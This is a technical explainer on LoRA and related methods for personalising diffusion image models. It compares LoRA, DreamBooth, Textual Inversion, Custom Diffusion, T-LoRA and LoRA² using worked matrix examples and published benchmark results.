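In the deepest cross-attention layers of early Stable Diffusion, the key matrix $W_K$ turns a text vector of 768 numbers into a key of 1,280 numbers, so it has 1,280 × 768 = 983,040 weights. A rank-4 correction needs 1,280 × 4 numbers for $B$ and 4 × 768 for $A$, or 8,192 in all, which is 120 times fewer. The size of the correction grows in proportion to its rank, and at rank 480 $B$ and $A$ together would hold as many numbers as $W_K$ itself.

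A case small enough to check by hand shows what the correction does to different inputs. Take rank 1, with $\alpha/r = 1$ and

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The correction and the new matrix are

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W = W_0 + BA = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 4 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

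Every entry of $W_0$ has changed, but the old and new matrices both map the input $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 7)$, because $(1, 1)$ is orthogonal to $A$ ($1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$). For the input $(1, 0)$, the old matrix gives $(1, 3)$ and the new one gives $(3, 4)$. The difference is $(2, 1)$, which is $B$.

Subtracting $BA$ from $W$ gives back $W_0$ exactly. (A computer rounds each sum, so repeated adding and subtracting can leave tiny errors, unless the program keeps a copy of $W_0$.)

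A low rank restricts how many kinds of change a LoRA correction can make, but any one of them can be large because nothing limits the size of the numbers in $B$. In the 768-dimensional case, a rank-4 correction ignores 764 independent directions of the input. For a random input, the remaining four contain on average about half a percent of its squared length. That figure can understate the correction's effect, because text vectors aren't random and training picks out the directions that matter for its own captions.

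### Merging the correction into the weights

After training, the software can keep $A$ and $B$ separate and compute the extra term at every layer, or it can calculate $W$ once and store it in place of $W_0$. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original.

Merging the correction into the frozen weights was the main advantage over earlier methods, which inserted small trainable layers, confusingly also called adapters, between the existing ones. Each inserted layer can run only after the previous layer finishes, which adds delay. When Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 on single short texts, two such designs slowed it by 21 and 30 percent.

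To switch from one task to another, the software subtracts $BA$ and adds another correction $B'A'$. At rank 4, with two matrices corrected per layer, a GPT-3 adapter takes up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. A hundred adapters and one shared model need about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. But a merged model can serve only one task at a time, so a company whose users each want a different adapter has to keep the corrections separate, which adds some computation.

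Multiplying $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1 applies part of the correction, giving a model between the original and the fully adapted one. One can also use a negative multiplier or add the corrections from several adapters.

### The low-rank hypothesis and its evidence

Hu and colleagues took the idea for such a restricted correction from earlier experiments, in which a language model still learned new tasks efficiently when researchers let it change only within a small, randomly chosen set of directions. They guessed that the useful change to each weight matrix also has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that a few directions contain most of that change.

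They tested the guess on GPT-3, whose attention matrices are 12,288 numbers wide. One of the two tasks was WikiSQL, in which the model turns an English question into a database query. The table gives the percentage of correct queries, with an uncertainty of about half a point. Full fine-tuning reached 73.8%.

| Matrices corrected | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
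| Query only | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| All four | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

The scores change little with rank (along each row) but a good deal with the choice of matrices (down each column). Rank 1 does as well as rank 64 as long as LoRA corrects more than the query matrix. Rank also made little difference on the other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where correcting the query and value matrices scored between 91.3 and 91.6 percent at every rank, against 89.5 for full fine-tuning.

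Hu and colleagues then trained one correction at rank 8 and another at rank 64 and compared the directions in each. The strongest direction was largely the same in both, while the rest overlapped little. They concluded that most of the extra directions at high rank were probably noise that had built up during training, which would explain why rank 1 did so well.

They also asked whether the correction adds something new or strengthens something the model already has. For one query matrix, in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, they measured the size of the part of $W_0$ that lies in the four directions of a rank-4 correction. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 61.95 for the whole of $W_0$.

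| Four directions taken from | Size of $W_0$ within them |
|---|---|
| $W_0$'s own strongest directions | 21.67 |
| The trained correction | 0.32 |
| A random matrix | 0.02 |

The correction's directions are much more present in $W_0$ than random directions, but far weaker than the main directions of $W_0$. The correction amplifies them by a factor of about 21, the ratio of its size (6.91) to the size of $W_0$ along these directions. Hu and colleagues read this as a sign that fine-tuning strengthens features that the model had learned but used little.

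That would fit the previous section's explanation of why four photographs can be enough, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a single matrix in one language model, and the factor depends heavily on the rank and was only about 2 at rank 64. I put more weight on the accuracy table, which doesn't depend on how one defines a direction.

Hu and colleagues don't expect small ranks to work for every task. For example, they think that if a model has to learn a language other than the one it was trained on, retraining all the weights could certainly work better than a small correction. Their experiments contain no images, so how closely learning a particular dog or painter resembles that case has to be tested separately.

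### Where LoRA and full fine-tuning part ways

Equal scores on a task don't mean that two methods changed the model in the same way. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the resulting weights with a singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

where the $u_i$ (the output directions) are all at right angles to one another, as are the $v_i$ (the input directions), and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each part.

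After full fine-tuning, the strongest parts looked much as they had before, with slightly different directions and strengths. After LoRA, some of the strongest parts had no counterpart in the original. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. In their definition, a direction $y_j$ of the tuned matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i\, \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the directions of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. They found intruders in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048 the LoRA-trained model had none among its strongest directions and looked like a fully fine-tuned one.

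This can be true even if LoRA also amplifies directions already present in the weights, as Hu and colleagues found. In a space with 768 directions at right angles, a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of 0.036 with each. A direction can therefore be a blend of many weak existing ones without closely matching any of them.

Intruders matter because models with more of them tend to forget more. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed this in RoBERTa, a smaller language model, even where both methods had learned the new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. Across those RoBERTa runs, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59.

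To test whether the intruders cause the forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30 percent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1 percent. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead made the forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders cause forgetting. It is also somewhat odd, because it means training had made them much stronger than the task required.

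This damage accumulates when corrections are merged one after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each finished correction into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than under full fine-tuning, with the worst losses at the lowest ranks. The researchers take this as a reason to keep adapters separate.

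They also found that models with $\alpha = 2r$ had fewer intruders and forgot less than models with $\alpha$ fixed at 8, although both did equally well on the new task. All these results are for language models. Something similar probably happens in image models, where LoRA also uses high learning rates, but the numbers may well differ.

### Simo Ryu brings LoRA to Stable Diffusion

In 2022 Simo Ryu, an independent programmer known online as cloneofsimo, applied LoRA to Stable Diffusion. According to *LoRA Support in Diffusers*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, Ryu was the first to do so.

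In the notes that came with the code, *Low-rank Adaptation for Fast Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Ryu explains that people wanted to try one another's fine-tuned models, but each was too large to download casually. Textual Inversion already produced small files, but Ryu thought its pictures were worse than those from a fully fine-tuned model. LoRA offered a compromise between Textual Inversion and full fine-tuning.

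Ryu followed Hu and colleagues in correcting only the attention layers, which in a U-Net include both cross-attention and self-attention. A later version of the notes, *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, adds options for the text encoder and for the U-Net's convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring positions in the latent. It also describes how to turn a fully fine-tuned model into an adapter by taking the difference between the tuned and original weights and using the singular value decomposition to keep only its strongest directions. This works to the extent that the difference has a low rank.

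According to the notes, an adapter is 1 to 6 megabytes and trains twice as fast as DreamBooth. The notes also report that LoRA sometimes beat full fine-tuning, but without a proper comparison, which was left to others.

Companies adopted LoRA within months. Hugging Face worked with Ryu to add it to its library in early 2023. Replicate, which runs models for its customers, also collaborated with Ryu. It reports in *Introducing LoRA* that training took about eight minutes, compared with twenty for DreamBooth. In its own trials, LoRA did better on styles and worse on faces, which didn't look quite like the person. Replicate gives no figures for this and invites users to report different results, so this is weak evidence at best.

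### How LoRA combines with DreamBooth

DreamBooth and LoRA do different jobs and can be used separately or together. DreamBooth supplies the training objective, which consists of captions with a rare word and a two-term loss that protects the class. LoRA determines which changes to the weights are possible. Posts like Replicate's present the two as rivals, but Replicate actually compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

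Ryu's later notes describe the combination as LoRA "applied to Dreambooth", with class pictures and rare tokens as before. The only difference is that each training step ends by adjusting $A$ and $B$ instead of the original weights.

The second term of the loss may still be useful with LoRA, because the model can drift while the adapter is on. Hugging Face's documentation says that freezing the weights makes a model less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. This is certainly true once the user removes the adapter.

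If the vectors for [V] and "dog" are fixed, a rank-1 correction to a value matrix $W_V$ responds to them through a single row vector, $a$. If $a$ responds to the vector for [V] and is orthogonal to the one for "dog", the white patch appears only when the prompt contains [V]. If $a$ responds to both, every dog gets some of the patch. As in the previous section's toy model, the first term of the loss allows either outcome, and only the second pushes $a$ away from the vector for "dog". A low rank can't do this, because it limits how many directions the correction responds to but not which ones.

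Many recipes skip the second term. Hugging Face's early example trains on "a photo of sks dog" for 500 steps without it. Recipes have kept the caption format more consistently. NVIDIA's *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit*, a guide for a 2026 model, calls for five to ten pictures per concept and a made-up word followed by a class noun, as in "tjtoy toy". It says the noun usually improves the result.

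### What training costs

The next table compares Hugging Face's figures for early Stable Diffusion, as reported in Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2023), with those in Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025). FLUX.1-dev is an open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in 2024. File sizes marked with an asterisk are calculated from the parameter counts.

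| | Stable Diffusion, 2023 | FLUX.1-dev, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 860 million parameters | 11.9 billion parameters |
| Full fine-tuned file | 3.4 GB* | 24 GB* |
| Adapter file | 3.29 MB | 9 MB* |
| Memory, full fine-tuning | – | about 120 GB (estimate) |
| Memory, LoRA | 11 GB | 26 GB |
| Memory, LoRA on a compressed base | – | 9 GB |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | about $10^{-6}$ | – |
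| Learning rate, LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |

The FLUX.1-dev adapter has rank 4 and contains 4.7 million trainable numbers, or 0.04 percent of the model. Hugging Face used it to teach the model the style of the art nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. With the compressed base, 700 training steps took 41 minutes on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, and would take about four hours on a card that Google lets people use for free.

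LoRA reduces training memory by much less than it reduces file size. For each trained weight, Adam stores two running averages and the software also stores the slope. LoRA avoids storing these for the frozen weights, but the frozen weights must still be in memory because every training step runs the whole network. At two bytes each, the weights of FLUX.1-dev fill 24 of the 26 gigabytes, so compressing them to four bits each, an approach called QLoRA, helps a lot.

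The reduction in training time is smaller still, about a quarter on GPT-3. Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics card with LoRA, compared with 32.5 with full fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation needs a learning rate about a hundred times higher than full fine-tuning does. Ryu warned users that an adapter would learn nothing at the rate they used for DreamBooth. A likely reason is that Adam moves each trainable number by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the error is. Under full fine-tuning, each output of a 1,280 by 768 matrix depends on 768 trainable weights, which can all shift slightly in a helpful direction. In a rank-4 correction, each output depends on only four numbers in $B$, so each number has to move much further. Changes to $A$ have little effect early on, because they are multiplied by $B$, which is still close to zero.

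Adapters have grown since. The model card for *Krea 2 Style LoRA Pair*, one user's pair of styles for Krea 2, lists 117.3 million trainable numbers and 447 mebibytes per file. Each file is 50 times the size of the FLUX.1-dev adapter because its rank is 8 times as high (32), it corrects more and larger matrices (another factor of 3), and it stores each number in twice as many bytes. Its trainable numbers still amount to only 1 percent of the model's 12 billion parameters.

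NVIDIA's guide uses an even higher rank, 256, for an adapter that holds two concepts. A user with enough memory loses little by choosing a high rank, and the guide doesn't compare 256 with a lower one, so these examples don't show that new concepts need such high ranks.

A training run is still cheap. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, puts the price at about 50 cents on a rented RTX 4090 for a model with 4 billion parameters. Batifol works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the model.

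An adapter can run on a different model from the one it was trained with, provided that the matrices have the same shapes. Krea, for example, recommends training adapters on the slower base version of Krea 2 and using them to make pictures with the faster distilled version. The correction $BA$ is then added to a different $W_0$. Presumably this works because distillation left the two sets of weights similar enough for the same directions to mean roughly the same things.

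### LyCORIS and the comparison of variants

LoRA's formula is one of several ways to describe a large matrix with few numbers. The open-source library LyCORIS collects some of them for Stable Diffusion. *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents the library and focuses on three designs.

- **LoCon** is LoRA extended to the convolutional layers.
- **LoHa** trains two low-rank products and multiplies them entry by entry: $\Delta W = (B_1A_1) \odot (B_2A_2)$. If each product has rank $r$, the result can have a rank of up to $r^2$. Ordinary LoRA with the same number of parameters reaches only $2r$. For $r = 4$, that is 16 against 8.
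- **LoKr** trains a small matrix $C$ and a larger block, and builds the correction as a grid of copies of the block, each multiplied by one entry of $C$. The ranks of the two multiply. The block can itself be a low-rank product, which makes for very small files.

LoHa and LoKr are both designed to allow a higher rank than LoRA without adding parameters. If rank were what limited LoRA's performance, both methods should learn a concept more faithfully than LoRA does.

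Yeh and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,706 pictures of anime characters, film characters, scenes, stuffed toys and styles. They compared LoRA, LoHa, LoKr and full fine-tuning in 26 configurations, trained each three times from different random starts, and saved the model at three points in each run. They generated 14,900 pictures from each of the resulting 234 models. Their overall ranking follows, where 5 is best.

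| | Likeness to the concept | Obedience to the prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| LoKr | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| LoRA | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LoHa | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Full fine-tuning scored both highest and lowest for likeness, with only the learning rate changed, and LoRA and its variants all scored in between. Most of the apparent difference between methods may therefore come from how strongly each one has learned, since the configurations that capture the concept best tend to produce less varied images. More training steps, a higher learning rate and a larger adapter had similar effects on the scores, at least within a reasonable range.

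The ranking also counts against the idea that rank is what limits these methods. LoHa can reach a higher rank than LoRA with the same number of parameters, yet it was less faithful, while LoKr was more faithful. Yeh and colleagues conclude that rank may not always predict how well a method works. They suggest LoHa for learning several simple concepts at once and LoKr, with its block left at full rank, for a single complex one. But they call the ranking tentative and stress that no method is best for everything.

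The choice of layers had a clearer effect. Training only the attention layers, as Ryu and Hugging Face did at first, substantially reduced likeness and improved the other scores. In one case the model learned a character's uniform only when the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, were also trained. Adding the convolutional layers made little measurable difference.

Yeh and colleagues argue that a bare caption such as "A photo of [V]" can give poor results. They instead listed whatever else was in each picture and left out the concept's own traits. If the caption for a photo of a dog mentions the lawn, for example, the model should be less likely to learn the lawn as part of the dog.

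The study doesn't settle how safe these methods are for the rest of the model. Yeh and colleagues left out DreamBooth's second loss term and generated no pictures from prompts without the new concept, which would reveal language drift.

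## Which weights and noise levels carry the new concept

Yeh and colleagues found that the choice of layers had a clearer effect than the choice of LoRA variant. A new concept can also go into parts of the model much smaller than a full set of attention layers, down to the vector for a single word. *AlignIT* (Agarwal, Karanam and Srinivasan, 2024) divides a prompt's path to the image into three stages: the token vectors, the text encoder, and the keys and values of cross-attention. Researchers have put new concepts into each stage.

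### One new word vector

Textual Inversion, the method of Gal and colleagues, changes only the first stage. It adds a placeholder word $S_*$ to the vocabulary and searches for the vector $v_*$ that gives the lowest denoising loss on three to five reference pictures:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_v(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\tau_v(y)$ is the encoded caption when $S_*$ has the vector $v$. The captions are neutral phrases such as "a photo of $S_*$". The search starts from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and runs for 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two V100 GPUs. In early Stable Diffusion, the learned vector would have 768 numbers and take up about 3 kilobytes.

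Because the network stays frozen, a prompt without $S_*$ gives exactly the same picture as before, so language drift can't happen. But freezing the network also reduces fidelity. Gal and colleagues say the method may capture the "semantic" essence of an object but have difficulty reproducing its precise shape.

They also found a trade-off between likeness to the subject and how closely the image follows the prompt. Vectors close to those of real words combine well with other words but miss details of the subject, while vectors further away give a better likeness but weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt. Changing the learning rate was enough to shift the balance. They also tried using two or three vectors per concept, and giving each reference picture its own extra word to absorb its background, but neither improved on the single vector.

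On the paper's likeness measure, which compares CLIP vectors, the generated pictures scored about as well as random photographs from the reference set. The paper cautions that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape, so this score can't show that one vector holds everything about an object.

### The keys and values of cross-attention

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, looked for a small set of weights that would hold more than one vector can. They first fine-tuned every weight in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion and measured how far each layer $l$ had moved relative to its original size:

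$$\Delta_l = \frac{\|\theta'_l - \theta_l\|}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

where $\theta_l$ and $\theta'_l$ are the layer's weights before and after training. They averaged this over the cross-attention layers, the self-attention layers and everything else. The cross-attention layers contain only 5 percent of the parameters, but their average change was clearly the largest. The example they plot is "moongate", a circular garden gate, with 135 training pictures. Other sets gave similar results.

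Their method, Custom Diffusion, therefore trains only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in these layers and a new word vector placed before the class noun, as in "V* dog". The matrices contain about 19 million of the U-Net's 860 million weights. The table compares Custom Diffusion with the alternatives on ten subjects. Both scores are CLIP similarities, and the size for Textual Inversion is calculated.

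| | Trained part | Stored | Prompt fidelity | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | 3 KB | 0.670 | 0.827 |
| Custom Diffusion | $W_K$, $W_V$ and a word vector | 75 MB | 0.795 | 0.775 |
| Same recipe, all layers | U-Net and a word vector | 3 GB | 0.795 | 0.748 |
| DreamBooth | U-Net | 3 GB | 0.781 | 0.776 |

Textual Inversion's high likeness score is misleading. Kumari and colleagues think the method overfitted, so its pictures resemble the reference pictures partly because they don't follow the prompt. When people compared it with Custom Diffusion, they were almost evenly split on likeness, but 73 percent preferred Custom Diffusion for following the prompt. In Ruiz and colleagues' study, Textual Inversion also lost clearly on likeness. Changing the learning rate alone shifts the method's balance between likeness and prompt following, so the two teams may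 have tested it at different balances.

The comparison with DreamBooth is closer. In a test on a larger set of 101 concepts, both methods used generated class pictures. Custom Diffusion scored 0.760 for prompt fidelity and 0.744 for likeness, while DreamBooth scored 0.752 on both. Custom Diffusion loses little or no measurable fidelity, and its file is 40 times smaller.

Custom Diffusion, which trains fewer weights, also seems to do less damage to other prompts than DreamBooth does. Kumari and colleagues generated everyday scenes and measured their distance from real photographs with a score called FID, where lower is better. The original Stable Diffusion scored 16.35. Ten Custom Diffusion models scored between 16.05 and 17.21, and ten DreamBooth models between 17.35 and 20.57. The smaller set of trained weights may not be the only reason, because Custom Diffusion also used 200 real, captioned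 photographs instead of generated pictures to preserve the model's general idea of the class.

In their tests, real photographs preserved the class better than generated ones. In the face experiment described earlier, by contrast, Flickr photographs ruined the class word. Their tests favour real photographs, because the training and comparison pictures came from the same collection. The best choice probably depends on the captions and the learning rate.

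### What the weight changes show about location

The 5 percent result shows which layers changed most, but a layer can change a lot without storing much of the concept. The measure divides each change by the size of the layer's original weights, so the same change looks larger in a layer whose weights started small. Adam makes this more likely because it tends to change all weights by similar amounts.

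Custom Diffusion gives better evidence, because it trains only the key and value matrices and a word vector. Its pictures followed prompts as well as those made by training the full U-Net, and people slightly preferred them for likeness, by 54 percent to 46. Training those matrices and the word vector was therefore enough for the subjects tested. The result doesn't show that DreamBooth stores a concept in the same weights when it trains every layer, or that other layers couldn't hold it.

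Even in Custom Diffusion, the new word vector holds part of the concept, although the matrices contain about 25,000 times as many numbers. When Kumari and colleagues kept the vector fixed at its starting value, likeness fell from 0.774 to 0.733 and prompt fidelity rose from 0.795 to 0.816.

Most of the visual knowledge also stays in layers that never change. Agarwal and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a dog but replaced the key and value for "dog" in every cross-attention layer with those for "zebra", and the model drew a zebra. The key and value determined which animal appeared, but the model could already draw one. Similarly, a Custom Diffusion model of one dog relies on the original network for fur, legs and shadows.

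The change to the matrices is also close to low-rank. Kumari and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the difference between the trained and original matrices and kept only the strongest parts, making up 60 percent of the total strength. This shrank the file fivefold with similar results. Keeping only 1 percent lost much of the likeness. But restricting the change to a low rank during training gave worse results, so being able to compress a change after training doesn't guarantee that low-rank training will work as well.

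Studies disagree on the effect of also training layers outside attention. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, training only the attention layers reduced likeness. *Diffu-LoRA* reports that restricting its own adapters to attention hardly changed likeness for a teapot, a dog and a cat, but lowered prompt fidelity by 0.004 to 0.007. These differences are small and come from only three subjects, so they are weak evidence against Yeh and colleagues' larger study.

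Diffusion transformers often lack separate cross-attention layers. For these models, *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) identifies the transformer blocks that contribute most to the subject's class, such as dogs in general when the subject is a particular dog, then runs DreamBooth on those blocks alone. This takes less computation than training the whole model, and the resulting model follows new prompts better and preserves more of the surrounding scene. Training only selected weights can therefore be useful in diffusion transformers too, although the best blocks to train can depend on the class.

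### How a new word affects its neighbours

Even when fine-tuning changes only the text pathway, the model may draw the user's cat correctly but leave out the ball or the garden that the prompt also mentions. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to changes in the keys and values of the other words.

In Textual Inversion, the text encoder processes all the word vectors together, so an unusual vector for the cat also changes the encodings of "ball" and "garden". In Custom Diffusion, the new $W_K$ and $W_V$ apply to every word in the prompt. CatVersion, which trains the last three attention layers of the text encoder, has a similar effect. In all three cases, the cross-attention maps for "ball" and "garden" looked quite different from the original model's.

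Their remedy, AlignIT, needs no further training:

1. Replace the new word with an ordinary class noun, such as "cat", and compute the keys and values for the whole prompt with the original model.
2. Give the customised model a dummy prompt in which the new word is the only meaningful one, and take that word's keys and values.
3. Put these in the position of "cat" and generate the picture.

Every other word then has the same keys and values as in the original model. Agarwal and colleagues report that this substantially improves prompt fidelity for all three methods while preserving the likeness. If so, much of the loss in prompt fidelity comes from changes to the other words' keys and values rather than from the new concept itself. The remedy suits methods that change only the text pathway. DreamBooth also changes layers that process the image, and swapping keys and values can't undo those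 changes.

### Why backgrounds and poses come along

If every reference picture shows the dog on a lawn, cross-attention makes it hard to keep the lawn out of new pictures. The new word acts on every position in the image, so Mao, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *RealCustom++* that strengthening its influence to improve the subject also strengthens its influence on the background.

More varied pictures help. Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025), in *T-LoRA*, trained ordinary LoRA adapters on one, two or three pictures of a subject with different backgrounds. Likeness stayed at about 0.90, while prompt fidelity rose from 0.232 to 0.245 and then 0.251. (They use a different version of CLIP from some of the other studies, so these scores can't be compared across papers.)

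Custom Diffusion creates some of this variety artificially. It randomly resizes the training pictures and adds matching words to the caption, such as "far away" or "close up". The caption then describes the subject's size, so the new word doesn't have to encode it. Without this step, likeness fell from 0.775 to 0.736, while prompt fidelity hardly changed.

Soboleva and colleagues blame the noisiest training steps for most of the copying. The reason is clearest with a single reference picture. Whatever the noise level, the lowest possible loss comes from recovering that exact picture, with the latent $z$:

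$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) = \frac{z_t - a_t z}{b_t}$$

The noise level determines what the model has to memorise to do this. At a low noise level, the noisy latent still shows a dog lying on the left of a lawn. The original model can recover that layout, so training mostly corrects details such as the dog's markings. At a very high noise level, almost nothing of the picture is left, and the original model's best estimate is a blur of many possible scenes. Training can improve on that estimate only by storing the dog's position, its pose and the lawn in the weights.

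Generation begins at these high noise levels. If the model has memorised one layout there, it fixes the new picture's composition early, and later steps can do little to change it.

### Training on one range of noise at a time

To test this, Soboleva and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on separate ranges of noise levels. The levels run from 0 (a clean picture) to 1,000 (almost pure noise).

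Training only on levels 800 to 1,000 quickly led to copied poses and backgrounds. Training on levels 500 to 800 gave richer scenes and good detail but lost the subject's overall shape. For example, a boot kept its metal fittings but came out too short. With levels 0 to 500, the images matched the prompt best but reproduced the subject worst, losing both shape and detail.

The noisiest levels therefore cause the most overfitting but also determine the subject's proportions, so training has to include them. The evidence from this first experiment is example pictures without scores, but it fits earlier research in which high noise levels set the coarse structure of an image.

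### T-LoRA's rank schedule

T-LoRA restricts the adapter at high noise instead of switching it off. If $r$ is the full rank, $r_{\min}$ the smallest and $T$ the highest noise level, the rank at level $t$ is

$$r(t) = \left\lfloor (r - r_{\min})\,\frac{T-t}{T} \right\rfloor + r_{\min}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $r = 64$, $r_{\min} = 32$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the adapter has rank 32 at level 1,000, rank 38 at 800, rank 48 at 500 and rank 64 at 0.

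The correction becomes $BM_tA$, where $M_t$ is a diagonal matrix with $r(t)$ ones followed by zeros. The zeros switch off the last components of the adapter at that noise level, during both training and generation. The first 32 components are active at every noise level, while the last ones are trained only on nearly clean images.

Switching off components works only if they do different things. In ordinary adapters for SD-XL, Soboleva and colleagues found that many components overlap. At a nominal rank of 64, far fewer than 64 directions accounted for 95 percent of the total strength, especially in cross-attention. Switching off half the components therefore removes little, because the rest point in nearly the same directions.

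They therefore start $A$ and $B$ with components at right angles to one another. LoRA's usual starting value of zero for $B$ has no directions, so T-LoRA starts with a nonzero product and subtracts it from the frozen weights:

$$W_t = W_0 - B_0S_0M_tA_0 + BSM_tA$$

$S$ is a diagonal matrix of strengths. At the start $B = B_0$, $S = S_0$ and $A = A_0$, so the last two terms cancel. The starting values are the weakest parts of the singular value decomposition of a random matrix. The team compared six ways of choosing them and found that stronger starting parts led to more overfitting. The earlier method AdaLoRA uses a penalty to push the components towards right angles, but that takes about 10,000 steps, and personalising a model usually takes only 1,000 to 2,000.

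### T-LoRA's results

The main test used 25 subjects with one training picture each. The table gives likeness first and prompt fidelity second. The likeness score excludes the background, so copying the training picture's background doesn't raise it.

| | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.890 / 0.250 | 0.900 / 0.243 | 0.901 / 0.232 |
| Rank schedule only | 0.894 / 0.259 | 0.902 / 0.256 | 0.902 / 0.240 |
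| T-LoRA | 0.899 / 0.255 | 0.897 / 0.260 | 0.900 / 0.256 |

Raising the rank makes ordinary LoRA follow the prompt less well, but it doesn't have this effect on T-LoRA. T-LoRA's schedule is enough on its own at rank 4, but at rank 64 most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA depends on the orthogonal initialization, as expected from the overlap between components.

A user could get much of the same benefit by choosing a low rank. Ordinary LoRA at rank 4 scores 0.250 for prompt fidelity, close to T-LoRA's 0.256 at rank 64, but loses 0.010 in likeness. At rank 64, T-LoRA's lead in prompt fidelity also shrinks with more pictures, from 0.024 with one to 0.012 with three.

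In a user study, 71 percent preferred T-LoRA to ordinary LoRA for following the prompt and 67 percent preferred it overall, but 61 percent thought ordinary LoRA gave the better likeness. The two methods' likeness scores differ by only 0.001, so the score doesn't measure something that people see. Soboleva and colleagues think people rewarded ordinary LoRA for copying the training picture. That is plausible, because the participants saw whole pictures, backgrounds included.

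The schedule also works on FLUX.1-dev. On ten subjects at rank 64, it raised prompt fidelity from 0.247 to 0.280 and likeness from 0.884 to 0.888. Adapters for this model already used nearly their full rank, so the team left out the orthogonal initialization. Users still have to choose the smallest rank. A minimum of half the full rank worked for most subjects, but a quarter often lost the likeness.

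### A different rank for each layer

T-LoRA varies the rank with the noise level but gives every layer the same schedule. Shenaj, Errica and Carta (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Created Equal*, instead learn a rank for each layer during training. Trying every combination is impossible because seven possible ranks and 100 layers would give $7^{100}$ combinations.

Their method, LoRA², gives each correction a list of decreasing weights:

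$$\Delta W = B\,\operatorname{diag}\big(f(1), \dots, f(D)\big)\,A, \qquad f(x) = e^{-\nu x} - e^{-\nu(x+1)}$$

Training adjusts one number $\nu$ per layer. The rank $D$ is the number of components needed for the weights to sum to 90 percent of the whole series' total, which is about $2.3/\nu$. A value of 0.036 gives rank 64, and 0.0045 gives rank 512. The layer gains components when training lowers $\nu$, because the weights then fall more slowly, and loses them when training raises it.

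The denoising loss alone favours high ranks, so LoRA² adds one term that pulls every layer towards a target rank and another that encourages each part of the image to attend to fewer words.

Shenaj and colleagues tested LoRA² on SD-XL with 29 of the 30 DreamBooth subjects and used the remaining one to choose the settings. With ordinary LoRA, higher ranks improved likeness but weakened prompt fidelity. Rank 64, a common default, was not the best choice for any subject on any score. LoRA² scored about the same as rank 512, with files of 0.40 gigabytes instead of 2.80. It had much better likeness and slightly worse prompt fidelity than rank 64, whose files are about the same size.

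One of the subjects was the yellow clock that Ruiz and colleagues could not generate from a text prompt. In the published examples, only LoRA² consistently kept the number three on the clock's face. LoRA at rank 512 lost it for two of the prompts, perhaps because the extra capacity went into the background.

Removing both extra terms increased the average file size from 0.41 to 2.7 gigabytes. DINO rose only from 0.689 to 0.699, and CLIP-T fell from 0.313 to 0.299.

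The comparison isn't entirely fair to ordinary LoRA, which trained for 1,000 steps while LoRA² trained for 500. Longer training weakens prompt fidelity, so some of the improvement may come from stopping earlier, although that can't explain the smaller files.

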